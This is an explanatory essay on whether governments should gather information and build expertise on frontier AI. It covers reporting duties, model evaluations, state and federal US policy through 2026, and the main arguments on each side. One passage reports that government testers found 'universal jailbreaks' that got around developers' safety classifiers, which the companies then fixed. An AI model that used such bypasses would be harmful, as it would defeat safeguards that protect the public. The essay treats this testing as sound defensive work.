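# Should Governments Gather Information and Build Expertise on Frontier AI, or Leave It Alone?

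## What governments know and can do about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them. Governments can write rules for these companies, collect information from them, and hire people who understand the technology well enough to interpret that information. Some people want governments to do none of this, mainly because they expect rules to slow progress and help rival states. Their critics think a government that has learned nothing about the technology will make bad decisions when it has to act.

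### The models and their makers

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can be used for many different tasks. In an early policy definition, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as foundation models that *could* severely threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The paper used "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to be dangerous, and many precautions are useful only if taken before anyone knows. It also conceded that the definition was too loose for a statute.

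To regulate frontier AI, legislators need criteria they can measure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. (Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second nonstop, would need about 116 days to reach that total.) The bill applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

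*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why training computation is an unreliable measure. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from learning to reason before it answers and from using extra computation when answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly staying under the 10²⁶ threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather identify the companies, for instance by what they spend on AI research. They counted five to ten such firms in the United States, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its frontier systems. The main developers elsewhere are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The choice of definition matters because it determines who has to report.

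As of the end of 2026, the leading models do much of the work at the companies that make them. They write most of the code at some of these companies, and they help design and run the experiments used to develop their successors. They are also highly capable at computer security. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. The models are also improving faster. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been roughly a year earlier.

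### What only the developers can see

Once a model is on sale, outsiders learn about it without anyone's permission, through users' complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analysis. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company that developed it produces none of these signals. Officials cannot tell on their own that such a model exists. It may also differ greatly from any model the public can use. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they can let an internal model change company code or start training runs.

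Developers have information that a government gets only if someone shares it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list what this includes: current and upcoming training runs, safety test results, records of incidents (including near misses), and the safeguards a company uses and when they failed. They note that a lack of such knowledge has often caught regulators off guard. For example, early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models.

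In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) extend the inventory to models that do research inside the company. They would ask how long these models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and what share of the company's internal AI computing goes to these models. A sharp rise in that last share could mean that AI is taking over more of the research.

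A minister may want to know whether AI is now speeding up AI development, and by how much, because the answer affects almost every other plan. If the pace has doubled, a ministry that needs two years to set up a testing unit will face much stronger models by the time the unit is ready.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had greatly sped up the company's research but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic also let METR's staff read a confidential version, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated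 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The minister could read that verdict, but not most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, but publication alone will not close the gap if competitors could use some of the facts that governments most want.

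Full access would not have settled the matter either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain about how to put it together. A government with full access but no experts to interpret the evidence would not be much better off.

### Rules, information and expertise

Governments therefore face three separate choices. The first is whether to impose rules specific to AI that limit what developers may build or release, or that set requirements for how they do it. (General law on fraud, hacking or defective products applies either way.) The second is whether to collect information from developers. The third is whether to build the staff, expertise, computing power, secure facilities and legal authority that government needs to understand AI and act on it.

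Reporting duties count here as information gathering, because a company that must file a report can still build and sell whatever it likes. Strictly speaking, these duties are also rules, which causes a good deal of confusion.

A government can have information, expertise or legal powers without having the other two. Britain has built expertise without passing an AI statute. California collects information, though Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments in general can handle detailed and sensitive reports securely. A government could also have strong powers and very little information. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, officials could demand a developer's code, data and model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). Kwon and Casper observe that officials would first have to know which company to ask,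 and if a system is used only inside the company that built it, they would have no reason to ask.

Still, the three depend on each other. According to Kolt and colleagues, reports are useful to a government body only if it can keep them secret, understand them, and act on them impartially. Those are mostly matters of capacity. But capacity is also of little use without access to the models, since even excellent testers would have little to test.

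By the end of 2025 five governments had put these pieces together in five different ways.

| Government | AI-specific rules | Information from developers | Expertise of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | None for frontier developers | Voluntary | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department |
| European Union | AI Act: duties to assess and reduce risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Compulsory documentation and reports of serious incidents | European AI Office |
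| United Kingdom | No general AI statute | Voluntary access to models | AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a testing body |
| China | Binding rules on generative AI services for the public, including rules on content and labelling | Security assessments and filings for services able to sway public opinion | State research institutes and technical bodies |
| Japan | 2025 AI law, mostly about promotion, with no penalties | A general duty to cooperate with government | Japan AI Safety Institute |

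The table's row for the United States omits state laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York followed with its RAISE Act in December, so large developers faced disclosure duties even while the federal government, wary of burdening the industry, asked for no disclosures.

Requiring companies to disclose information does not guarantee that governments can see what happens inside them. China's main instrument, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. In Europe, Kwon and Casper find, the detailed report on a model is due when the developer puts the model on the market. For internal systems, the main document is a much more general safety framework, although developers must report serious incidents throughout a model's life. Japan's AI Promotion Act relies on companies'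 cooperation instead. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but it cannot fine them under the act.

### From publication to permission

The tools range from light to heavy. Transparency requirements, which legally oblige developers to publish information, are among the lightest. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Roughly, this means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years.

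Under a reporting requirement, developers give information to a government body, usually in confidence. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. According to Kwon and Casper, the weakness is that officials receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently.

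Reporting to officials usually involves more detail than publication, so it ranks as more intrusive. A developer might still prefer it. Winter and Bullock note that forcing companies to reveal trade secrets to everyone harms innovation, and that a confidential channel lets officials collect more sensitive detail without that harm. Charnock and colleagues would similarly give the public high-level summaries and give regulators or trusted outsiders the specifics.

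A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws. Developers and outside groups like METR run evaluations all the time, but an evaluation becomes intrusive when a government does the testing and needs access that customers never get. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways around the filters, including "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen them.

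In a pre-release review, the government tests a model before its developer makes it widely available. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a US executive order from June 2026, provides for a voluntary version. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The review may delay a release, but it does not in itself give officials the right to block it.

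Under a licensing rule, nobody may release a model without government approval. Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility of licensing the development of frontier models as well as their release. The American order expressly states that it does not authorise licensing. In practice, licensing can be hard to distinguish from pre-release review. If no law requires approval but developers cannot in fact release a model without the government's consent, the arrangement is *de facto* licensing.

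How intrusive a tool is doesn't depend on whether it is compulsory. Companies published safety frameworks before any law required it, and a voluntary test of a model can be far more intrusive than a legal requirement to publish a web page.

### Who wants none of it?

A government with no AI-specific rules, no collection of information and no expertise of its own would have what can be called a no-restriction posture. Hardly anyone defends this posture in its pure form, and none of the five governments in the table had adopted it. The writer Adam Thierer is a leading advocate of permissionless innovation, the principle that new technology should be allowed by default and any harms handled afterwards under general law. According to Winter and Bullock, even he would have government enforce existing law and help industry set voluntary standards. Dean Ball wants private bodies to do much of the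 governing, but with a competent public office to oversee them. He and Ramakrishnan also argued that the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Ball joined the Trump administration's science and technology office soon after writing that.

Agreement on testing is even wider. Winter and Bullock could find almost nobody who publicly opposes more investment in evaluations, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration had all called for it. But such agreement takes little commitment. They also say that Washington treated the 2025 Senate bill, which would have set up a federal evaluation programme, as a gesture with no serious chance of passing.

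Most disputes are about whether a government should decline to build expertise, require companies to report information, or make rules specific to AI. A libertarian can oppose every AI-specific rule and still want a well-staffed testing unit, and a company can welcome government testers but object to a duty to report. The harder disagreement is with people who distrust government expertise because they think an agency able to regulate will eventually look for reasons to do so.

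## The case for leaving frontier AI developers alone

Most opponents of AI rules start from permissionless innovation, and few people have argued for it longer than Adam Thierer, now a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute. *Counterpoint*, a 2018 essay he wrote with Andrea O'Sullivan, contrasted it with the precautionary principle, under which a government limits or bans a technology in advance if it thinks the risks are too great. Thierer and O'Sullivan wanted the permissionless approach for AI, but they allowed an exception for applications that pose "true and immediate threats to society", such as killer robots. The exception did little to limit their position in 2018, when they thought self-directing AI was still far off. Much of the present disagreement is about whether frontier models now fall under that exception.

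### What they would have government do

Everyone on this side wants government to enforce existing laws. They disagree about what else it should do, and some accept substantial government involvement beyond enforcement.

In his House testimony *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to stop states from regulating frontier models and the labs that build them. He wanted CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to oversee the models' safety and security instead, and said Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. He was also open to light federal rules, possibly including transparency requirements, if they passed a strict cost-benefit test. He objected to European-style regulation, which he said treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent". So the best-known defender of permissionless innovation would let government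 build expertise on frontier AI, and might let it gather information too.

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute similarly supports voluntary testing. In the Washington Examiner article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), he opposed licensing but welcomed the voluntary agreements that let CAISI test models before launch, and called the unit an "early alert system". Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) would rely more on the companies. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), he would have developers police themselves and use lawsuits to punish them when they fail.

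Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, comes closer to wanting the government to gather no information at all. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) asked Congress to override restrictive state laws, shield model developers from liability when other people misuse their models, and create safe harbours for companies that follow minimal practices. He also asked for a legal right to use computing power, a clear division of liability between developers and the businesses that deploy their models, and the release of more federal data for training. None of these six requests would give the government information about frontier AI. Chilson also complained about a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry that ordered five large companies to disclose details of their AI investments. He was addressing a hearing on competition, though, so his silence on testing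 may not mean he opposes it.

The investor Marc Andreessen would let companies build AI as fast as they can and have governments use it to strengthen society's defences against its misuse. David Sacks, another investor, became the White House's AI adviser in 2025 and signed a federal plan that called for government testing of frontier models. Vice President JD Vance promised policies to help the industry grow. But he also made a demand about models' output, insisting that AI "must remain free from ideological bias" (quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025).

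Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, came closest to a flat refusal. According to a column in The Blaze, he did not believe Congress should pass any AI regulations. Even staunch libertarians would allow some, according to the same column.

### Regulators cannot know enough yet

To write a good rule in advance, an official has to know roughly what a technology will do and how people will use it. Nobody knows this in the early years, so an early rule will probably miss the real harms and obstruct something useful. It is better to wait for harms to appear and then deal with them.

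Lyons gives the version most specific to AI. In May 2026 he argued against a reported White House plan to vet models the way the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. He said that a drug's fixed chemistry limits its risks and lets testers measure them, whereas a language model's behaviour emerges from billions of parameters and users can give it an almost endless variety of inputs. Developers have complete access to their own models and still can't predict or eliminate hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Lyons doubts that an agency could do better, and thinks a certificate of safety would give people "a false sense of security". A Cato Institute commentary calls designing a comprehensive framework this early "perhaps the height of policymaker hubris".

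This is a good argument against certifying models as safe, and against detailed technical rules in general. California's computing threshold, which a small but very capable model can fall below, is the sort of mistake we should expect if the argument is right. But officials who know too little to regulate well could learn more, so it is a poor argument against gathering information. Thierer half concedes this when he says states should keep out because their officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials can draw on. That reason holds only if the federal government has the expertise.

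Uncertainty also makes it hard to be confident that the harms will be small enough to fix afterwards. The Cato commentary claims that the benefits of every past technology dwarfed its downsides, but asbestos and leaded petrol are fairly obvious counterexamples. Winter and Bullock, who want government to build expertise, make the milder claim that new technologies have "typically (though not invariably)" done more good than harm in the long run. That supports allowing new technologies by default, but it doesn't help anyone predict which ones will be exceptions.

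### The benefits nobody sees

When a regulator delays a useful product, people die who would have lived, but nobody can identify them. The victims of a harmful product can be identified, so officials get blamed for approving it and rarely for delays. They will therefore tend to be too cautious, and a government that wants to save lives should lean the other way.

For example, Thierer and O'Sullivan say that the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers, caused up to 15,000 deaths in the 1980s. They also cite a model from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25% delay leads to 112,400. The case for hurrying depends on an estimate that the cars could eventually prevent up to 90% of road deaths.

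Andreessen makes the point most starkly in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it", a line quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), and called preventable deaths that result from holding AI back a form of murder. The potential economic losses are also large, though people disagree widely about their size. The Cato commentary cites forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 1 or 2% to 15% to American GDP over a decade.

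This argument is stronger against policies that cause longer delays. It applies fully to a licensing system, which could hold up a model for months, and less to a 30-day review. A duty to publish a safety framework takes up staff time but need not delay a release. The examples also concern drugs and cars, where a regulator decides whether a product may go on sale. The government could learn a great deal about frontier models without making that decision.

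Leaving developers alone can also have unseen victims. If a government tester finds a way around a model's safeguards and the company fixes it, the people an attacker would have harmed never find out that they were protected. A fair comparison would include these people, but nobody can reliably count them.

### Rules outlast their reasons

A new rule soon acquires defenders. Agencies hire people to enforce it, companies build departments to comply with it, and firms that have already paid to comply would rather their competitors pay too. Legislators move on to other things. AI changes so fast that an early rule will probably become outdated, and by then it will be hard to remove. Critics of early regulation therefore advise waiting until a rule is very likely to be right before adopting it.

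Winter and Bullock accept much of this. They think regulatory systems are much harder to change than people expect, which is partly why they would build expertise before writing rules. Londoño has a related worry. He expects rules to keep getting harsher if the government tightens them whenever a more powerful model appears.

The record on reversing AI rules is mixed so far. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026, before it had taken effect, replaced it with a narrower one based on notices to consumers. Neither measure had time to build up an agency or an industry of compliance advisers, so perhaps they were undone too early to be a fair test. Still, legislators can evidently reverse an AI law if they act quickly.

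Laws that protect companies persist too. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which gave websites broad immunity for what their users post, and it is still in force after decades of complaints from both parties. In 2025 some opponents of regulation proposed banning state AI laws for ten years. If officials can't foresee AI that far ahead, that is also a reason to hesitate over such a ban.

### Large firms help to write the rules

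The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation, because they can use their political influence to shape it and keep competitors out. Chilson applies this to AI. Compliance has large fixed costs for lawyers, paperwork and testing, and a company with billions in revenue can afford them far more easily than a start-up can. Rules meant to make AI safe could therefore leave the market to the few companies that already dominate it.

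Fortune (2023) reports that Andreessen compared AI's critics to two groups that supported Prohibition, the "Baptists", who sincerely thought alcohol was ruining America, and the "Bootleggers", who stood to get rich if it became illegal. Vance made a similar point in Paris in February 2025, when he suggested that if a huge incumbent requests a safety rule, leaders should ask whom it really benefits. Lyons recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons doesn't doubt that Altman was sincere about safety, but says the request surprised economists less than it surprised most people.

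In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The quarrel seems to have grown out of Anthropic's support for SB 53. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the criticism "perplexing", according to The Decoder. He said the company had backed the bill because federal progress was slow, and that simple national standards could protect smaller firms.

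SB 53 fits Sacks's argument poorly because its heavier duties fall only on the largest developers. Anthropic was supporting requirements that would apply to itself but not to most start-ups. The Cato commentary objects that rules based on computing power favour large companies over newcomers who find more efficient methods. That seems backwards for a threshold like California's, since a newcomer who trains a good model with little computing power stays below it and has no duties under it. The objection is much stronger against licensing, where every entrant would need approval.

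The big companies have not kept asking for regulation, either. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) notes that Altman's message had changed when he returned to the Senate in 2025, where he warned against requiring government approval before a release. If OpenAI had wanted licensing to protect it from competitors, it gave up fairly quickly. Companies also lobby to avoid rules. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation. Stigler's reasoning gives as much cause to be suspicious of that money as of Altman's request in 2023.

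### The law already covers most harms

Existing law already applies to AI companies and to people who use their models. Using a model to commit fraud, for example, is still fraud. Thierer and O'Sullivan list legal options already open to victims, including product defect law, contract law and class actions. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and specialised agencies cover AI in their own fields, as the FDA does for medicine. If these laws can deal with the harms, a new AI law adds costs and little benefit. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* concludes that Congress should address risks only "where existing laws are demonstrated to come up short".

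Lyons adds that each lawsuit shows which capability or design choice caused a real injury, and that industry standards can grow out of the results. He admits that this process is slower and messier than licensing, but thinks it adapts better. He also points to Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos, a model that proved very good at finding software flaws. The company discovered the danger in its own tests. Without any government ordering it to, it held the model back from the public and gave a small group of companies access so they could improve their defences.

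This argument is persuasive for ordinary harms. A bank that uses a biased lending model, or a company that sells a defective chatbot, can expect to be sued. The argument weakens as the harm grows. A court can't make a company pay more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, the threat of further damages adds little deterrence. Plaintiffs also need to know what happened, which is difficult if the model never left the company's own computers. And the Mythos case depended on Anthropic's choices, so it is weak evidence of what a less careful developer would do with a similar model.

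Some people who rely on existing law also want less of it to apply. Lyons counts on lawsuits to keep developers careful, while Chilson would protect developers from many of those lawsuits. Both could be right about different cases, since it may be unfair to blame a developer for every crime a customer commits. But a government that took Chilson's advice would have to rely more on something other than liability, and his list doesn't include a substitute.

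### The internet, home taping and nuclear power

Opponents of regulation usually begin with the early internet. Thierer says that Congress and the Clinton administration let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s, and that the United States came to lead almost every part of the industry as a result. Europe regulated more and has far fewer large technology companies. Londoño adds that no lawmaker thirty years ago foresaw online shopping or the small businesses that depend on it, so stricter rules would have blocked both without lawmakers realizing it.

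The record is impressive, but a single case can't show how much of the success came from the policy. The United States also had deep capital markets, strong universities and one huge domestic market, and the Cato commentary itself gives much of the credit to immigrants. "Hands-off" is also slightly misleading, because Congress helped the industry with laws such as Section 230.

Washington left online commerce largely alone, but it handled the military side of the technology quite differently. The Defense Department paid for the network that the internet grew out of. For much of the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software, which worried its intelligence agencies, as a munition, and it kept tight limits on exports until 2000.

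The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 responded to record companies' fear that people would use digital recorders to make endless perfect copies of music. It required manufacturers to build in a system that blocked copies of copies, and to pay a levy on each machine. But the Act covered only devices made mainly for recording audio, which left out the personal computer. In 1999 a federal appeals court decided that it didn't cover an early MP3 player either, because the player took its songs from a computer's hard drive. Winter and Bullock cite the Act as a warning to anyone who wants to regulate a technology's future. The Act also supports the point about persistence, since it is still law.

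A music recorder has almost no military use, so nobody had a security reason to watch the technology closely, and the failed law did fairly little damage. The computers that made the recorder obsolete did have military uses, and through the 1990s the government restricted exports of the more powerful ones. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop machine as fast enough to be covered by the restrictions.

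Nuclear power is the precedent where regulation did the most harm. Winter and Bullock accept that excessive regulation made it too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more reactors would have prevented. Similar caution about AI could do as much harm if AI could bring comparable benefits.

Yet no government could have left nuclear technology to the market. Congress gave the government a monopoly on it in 1946 and licensed private companies to build reactors only from 1954. As Winter and Bullock point out, hardly anyone would defend a private right to buy nuclear weapons, even if the rules for power stations turned out very badly. The civilian and military uses were also hard to separate, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs.

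Winter and Bullock think that support for leaving AI alone usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubting that AI will become very powerful. This seems right to me about people who want it left entirely alone, and it explains why people disagree about the same precedents. The 1990s are instructive to someone who expects AI to resemble the web, but not to someone who expects it to matter in war as much as nuclear fission. An opponent of regulation could reply that government should control the military uses and leave the commercial ones free. That was already difficult with encryption, and it may be harder with a model like Mythos, because the skill that helps a company find its own software flaws also helps an attacker find them.

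### Federal policy in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Among other things, the order had required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to find and undo measures that hindered American AI.

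Vance took the message abroad in February, telling the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" just as it was taking off. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a statement of permissionless innovation. Vance credited America's "open regulatory environment" for its lead, and said that more than half of the $700 billion companies were likely to spend on AI in 2028 would go to the United States, according to the government broadcaster VOA.

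In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. In it, the White House described a race for global dominance, chiefly with China, and promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). It also discouraged agencies from sending AI money to states with burdensome AI laws. These parts of the plan seem consistent with the views of Thierer and Chilson.

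But the plan also called for CAISI to work with developers and lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, and for agencies to recruit leading AI researchers so that the government could keep testing the newest systems. The administration had dropped compulsory reporting and opposed new rules, but it kept a testing unit and wanted more experts. The Cato commentary supported the deregulation but argued that the plan still put too much faith in government, for example in its schemes for worker training and investment.

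### Overriding the states

With no federal rules for frontier developers, the states became the main obstacle to a hands-off policy. In September 2025, Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills across the country. He feared that one or two large states would set the rules for everyone, since a company can't easily build a separate model for California. The count overstates the problem for frontier developers, because most such bills concern other things, such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. Chilson, who put the number above 900 that April, acknowledged that some of the bills were helpful and well targeted.

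Opponents of these bills wanted federal law to override state law, which is called federal preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Supporters said the moratorium would spare start-ups what RealClearPolicy's *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025) called "an unmanageable tangle". Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and briefly considered shortening it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

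The moratorium lost badly, but the vote didn't show that 99 senators wanted to regulate frontier AI. The moratorium would have reached far beyond frontier developers, and many critics worried that it would block state laws protecting children or musicians. It also offered no federal rules to replace the state rules it would have blocked. State legislators objected too. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, writing jointly from seven states, defended their role.

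Republican leaders tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress again passed nothing. On 11 December Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States whose rules the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*).

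By then the administration needed Congress's help and began to offer concessions. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and no new federal body to regulate AI. McGarry (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, praised it as permissionless innovation but disliked its grants for small businesses. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that the White House went further in June, offering to support federal online safety laws if Congress preempted state AI laws. That would have given technology companies new federal duties in exchange for removing state ones.

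In July the FTC tried a different route, seeking comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this. By then Colorado had rewritten its law, before any court ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Elsewhere the threats had little visible effect. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the president's warning.

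Congress has largely moved from considering a ban on state AI laws without federal rules to bargaining over what the federal rules should contain. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws for three years. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas include the subjects on which California has already legislated, so the bill's wording matters a good deal to frontier companies.

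Trahan's new version of 19 November would set a federal minimum and let states keep any law that protects people more. Companies would still face much of the patchwork of state laws they wanted Congress to remove. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but Trump can still veto what they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) sees room for the two sides to compromise on a light federal law.

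## The case for gathering information and building expertise before writing rules

Many opponents of AI rules say that officials know too little to write good ones. Another group agrees, so it wants government to collect information and hire people who can interpret it, before anyone knows which restrictions will be needed. This group would put off most restrictions on developers.

### Measuring AI continuously

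In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Anthropic's Jack Clark set out an early and detailed version of this proposal. They compared AI with inflation and road traffic, which governments track all the time because they couldn't manage an economy or plan roads without the figures. For AI, governments mostly convened experts when something came up, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow. Facial recognition and deepfakes had taken governments by surprise, although researchers had been working on the underlying technology for well over a decade.

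Whittlestone and Clark wanted government to measure both AI systems already on the market and the research likely to produce new ones. NIST had shown how to test products in 2019, when it examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many performed noticeably worse for some demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted tests like this to run continuously, because companies constantly update their systems. To follow research, officials could count the papers in each field, track scores on standard benchmarks, and estimate how much data and computing power the leading projects use. If these measures showed that tools for attacking software were improving faster than tools for defending it, for instance, a government could put more money into defence.

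Under their plan, government would choose the questions and keep the core data and tools, but could pay universities or companies to do some of the work. Doing much of it in-house would train public servants whom other departments could consult. The plan would start with small pilot projects, each tied to something a particular department needed to know, so that government would not end up with a measurement office whose findings never reached the people making decisions.

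The information governments gather would help officials check whether products comply with the law, decide which research to fund, and compare their country's AI industry with others. It would also give early warning of new risks. Some uses need no AI-specific rules. For example, if a government published a ranking of AI systems by fairness, buyers could put pressure on the companies at the bottom.

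Under Whittlestone and Clark's plan, officials would generally see only what an ordinary customer could see, without special access to a company's intellectual property, though the plan allowed for some confidential sharing about security threats. This limit matters more now than it did in 2021. A government could learn a lot this way when researchers published most of their important work, but it would learn much less about a model that a company uses only internally.

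Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments ignored their advice, AI products would keep surprising policymakers, who would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking", and private companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own interests. Britain and the United States set up testing units in 2023, so the prediction remains largely untested. Still, much of what the public knows about AI speeding up research at Anthropic comes from the company itself and from METR, which saw the evidence because Anthropic agreed to show it.

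### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock published a much larger proposal in April 2026. The "optionality" in their essay's title refers to what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. By this they mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
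2. People are profoundly uncertain about what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Government needs years to build the capacity for that oversight, so it can't wait until transformative AI exists.

They don't try to prove the first of these, since others have debated it at length. They conclude from the four together that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. The "radical" part is the preparation, on which they would have governments spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital, because even a small chance of improving such a transition would justify it.

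Many of Winter and Bullock's measures would bring in information. Developers would publish what isn't sensitive and report the rest to a federal agency, and auditors would later check whether companies' safety policies were adequate and followed. Employees could also warn the government. California's SB 53 protects only certain employees who work on catastrophic risk, so Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would protect people who report a serious and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law. They point out that a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Claude Mythos without warning.

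They also want information to be easier to share. Agencies would set up secure channels with each other and with close allies, and regulators would make clear that AI companies can exchange certain safety information without breaching antitrust law.

To build expertise, Winter and Bullock would have Congress write CAISI into statute, widen its role and give it more money. The government would pay specialists more and hire them faster, and it might also keep a reserve corps of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. They want more talent than current work requires so that the government can respond quickly. They would also have the federal government write voluntary security standards for AI companies and perhaps make them a condition of federal contracts. Security matters here because once a foreign government steals a model's weights, officials can no longer gain time by asking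 the developer to delay the model's release.

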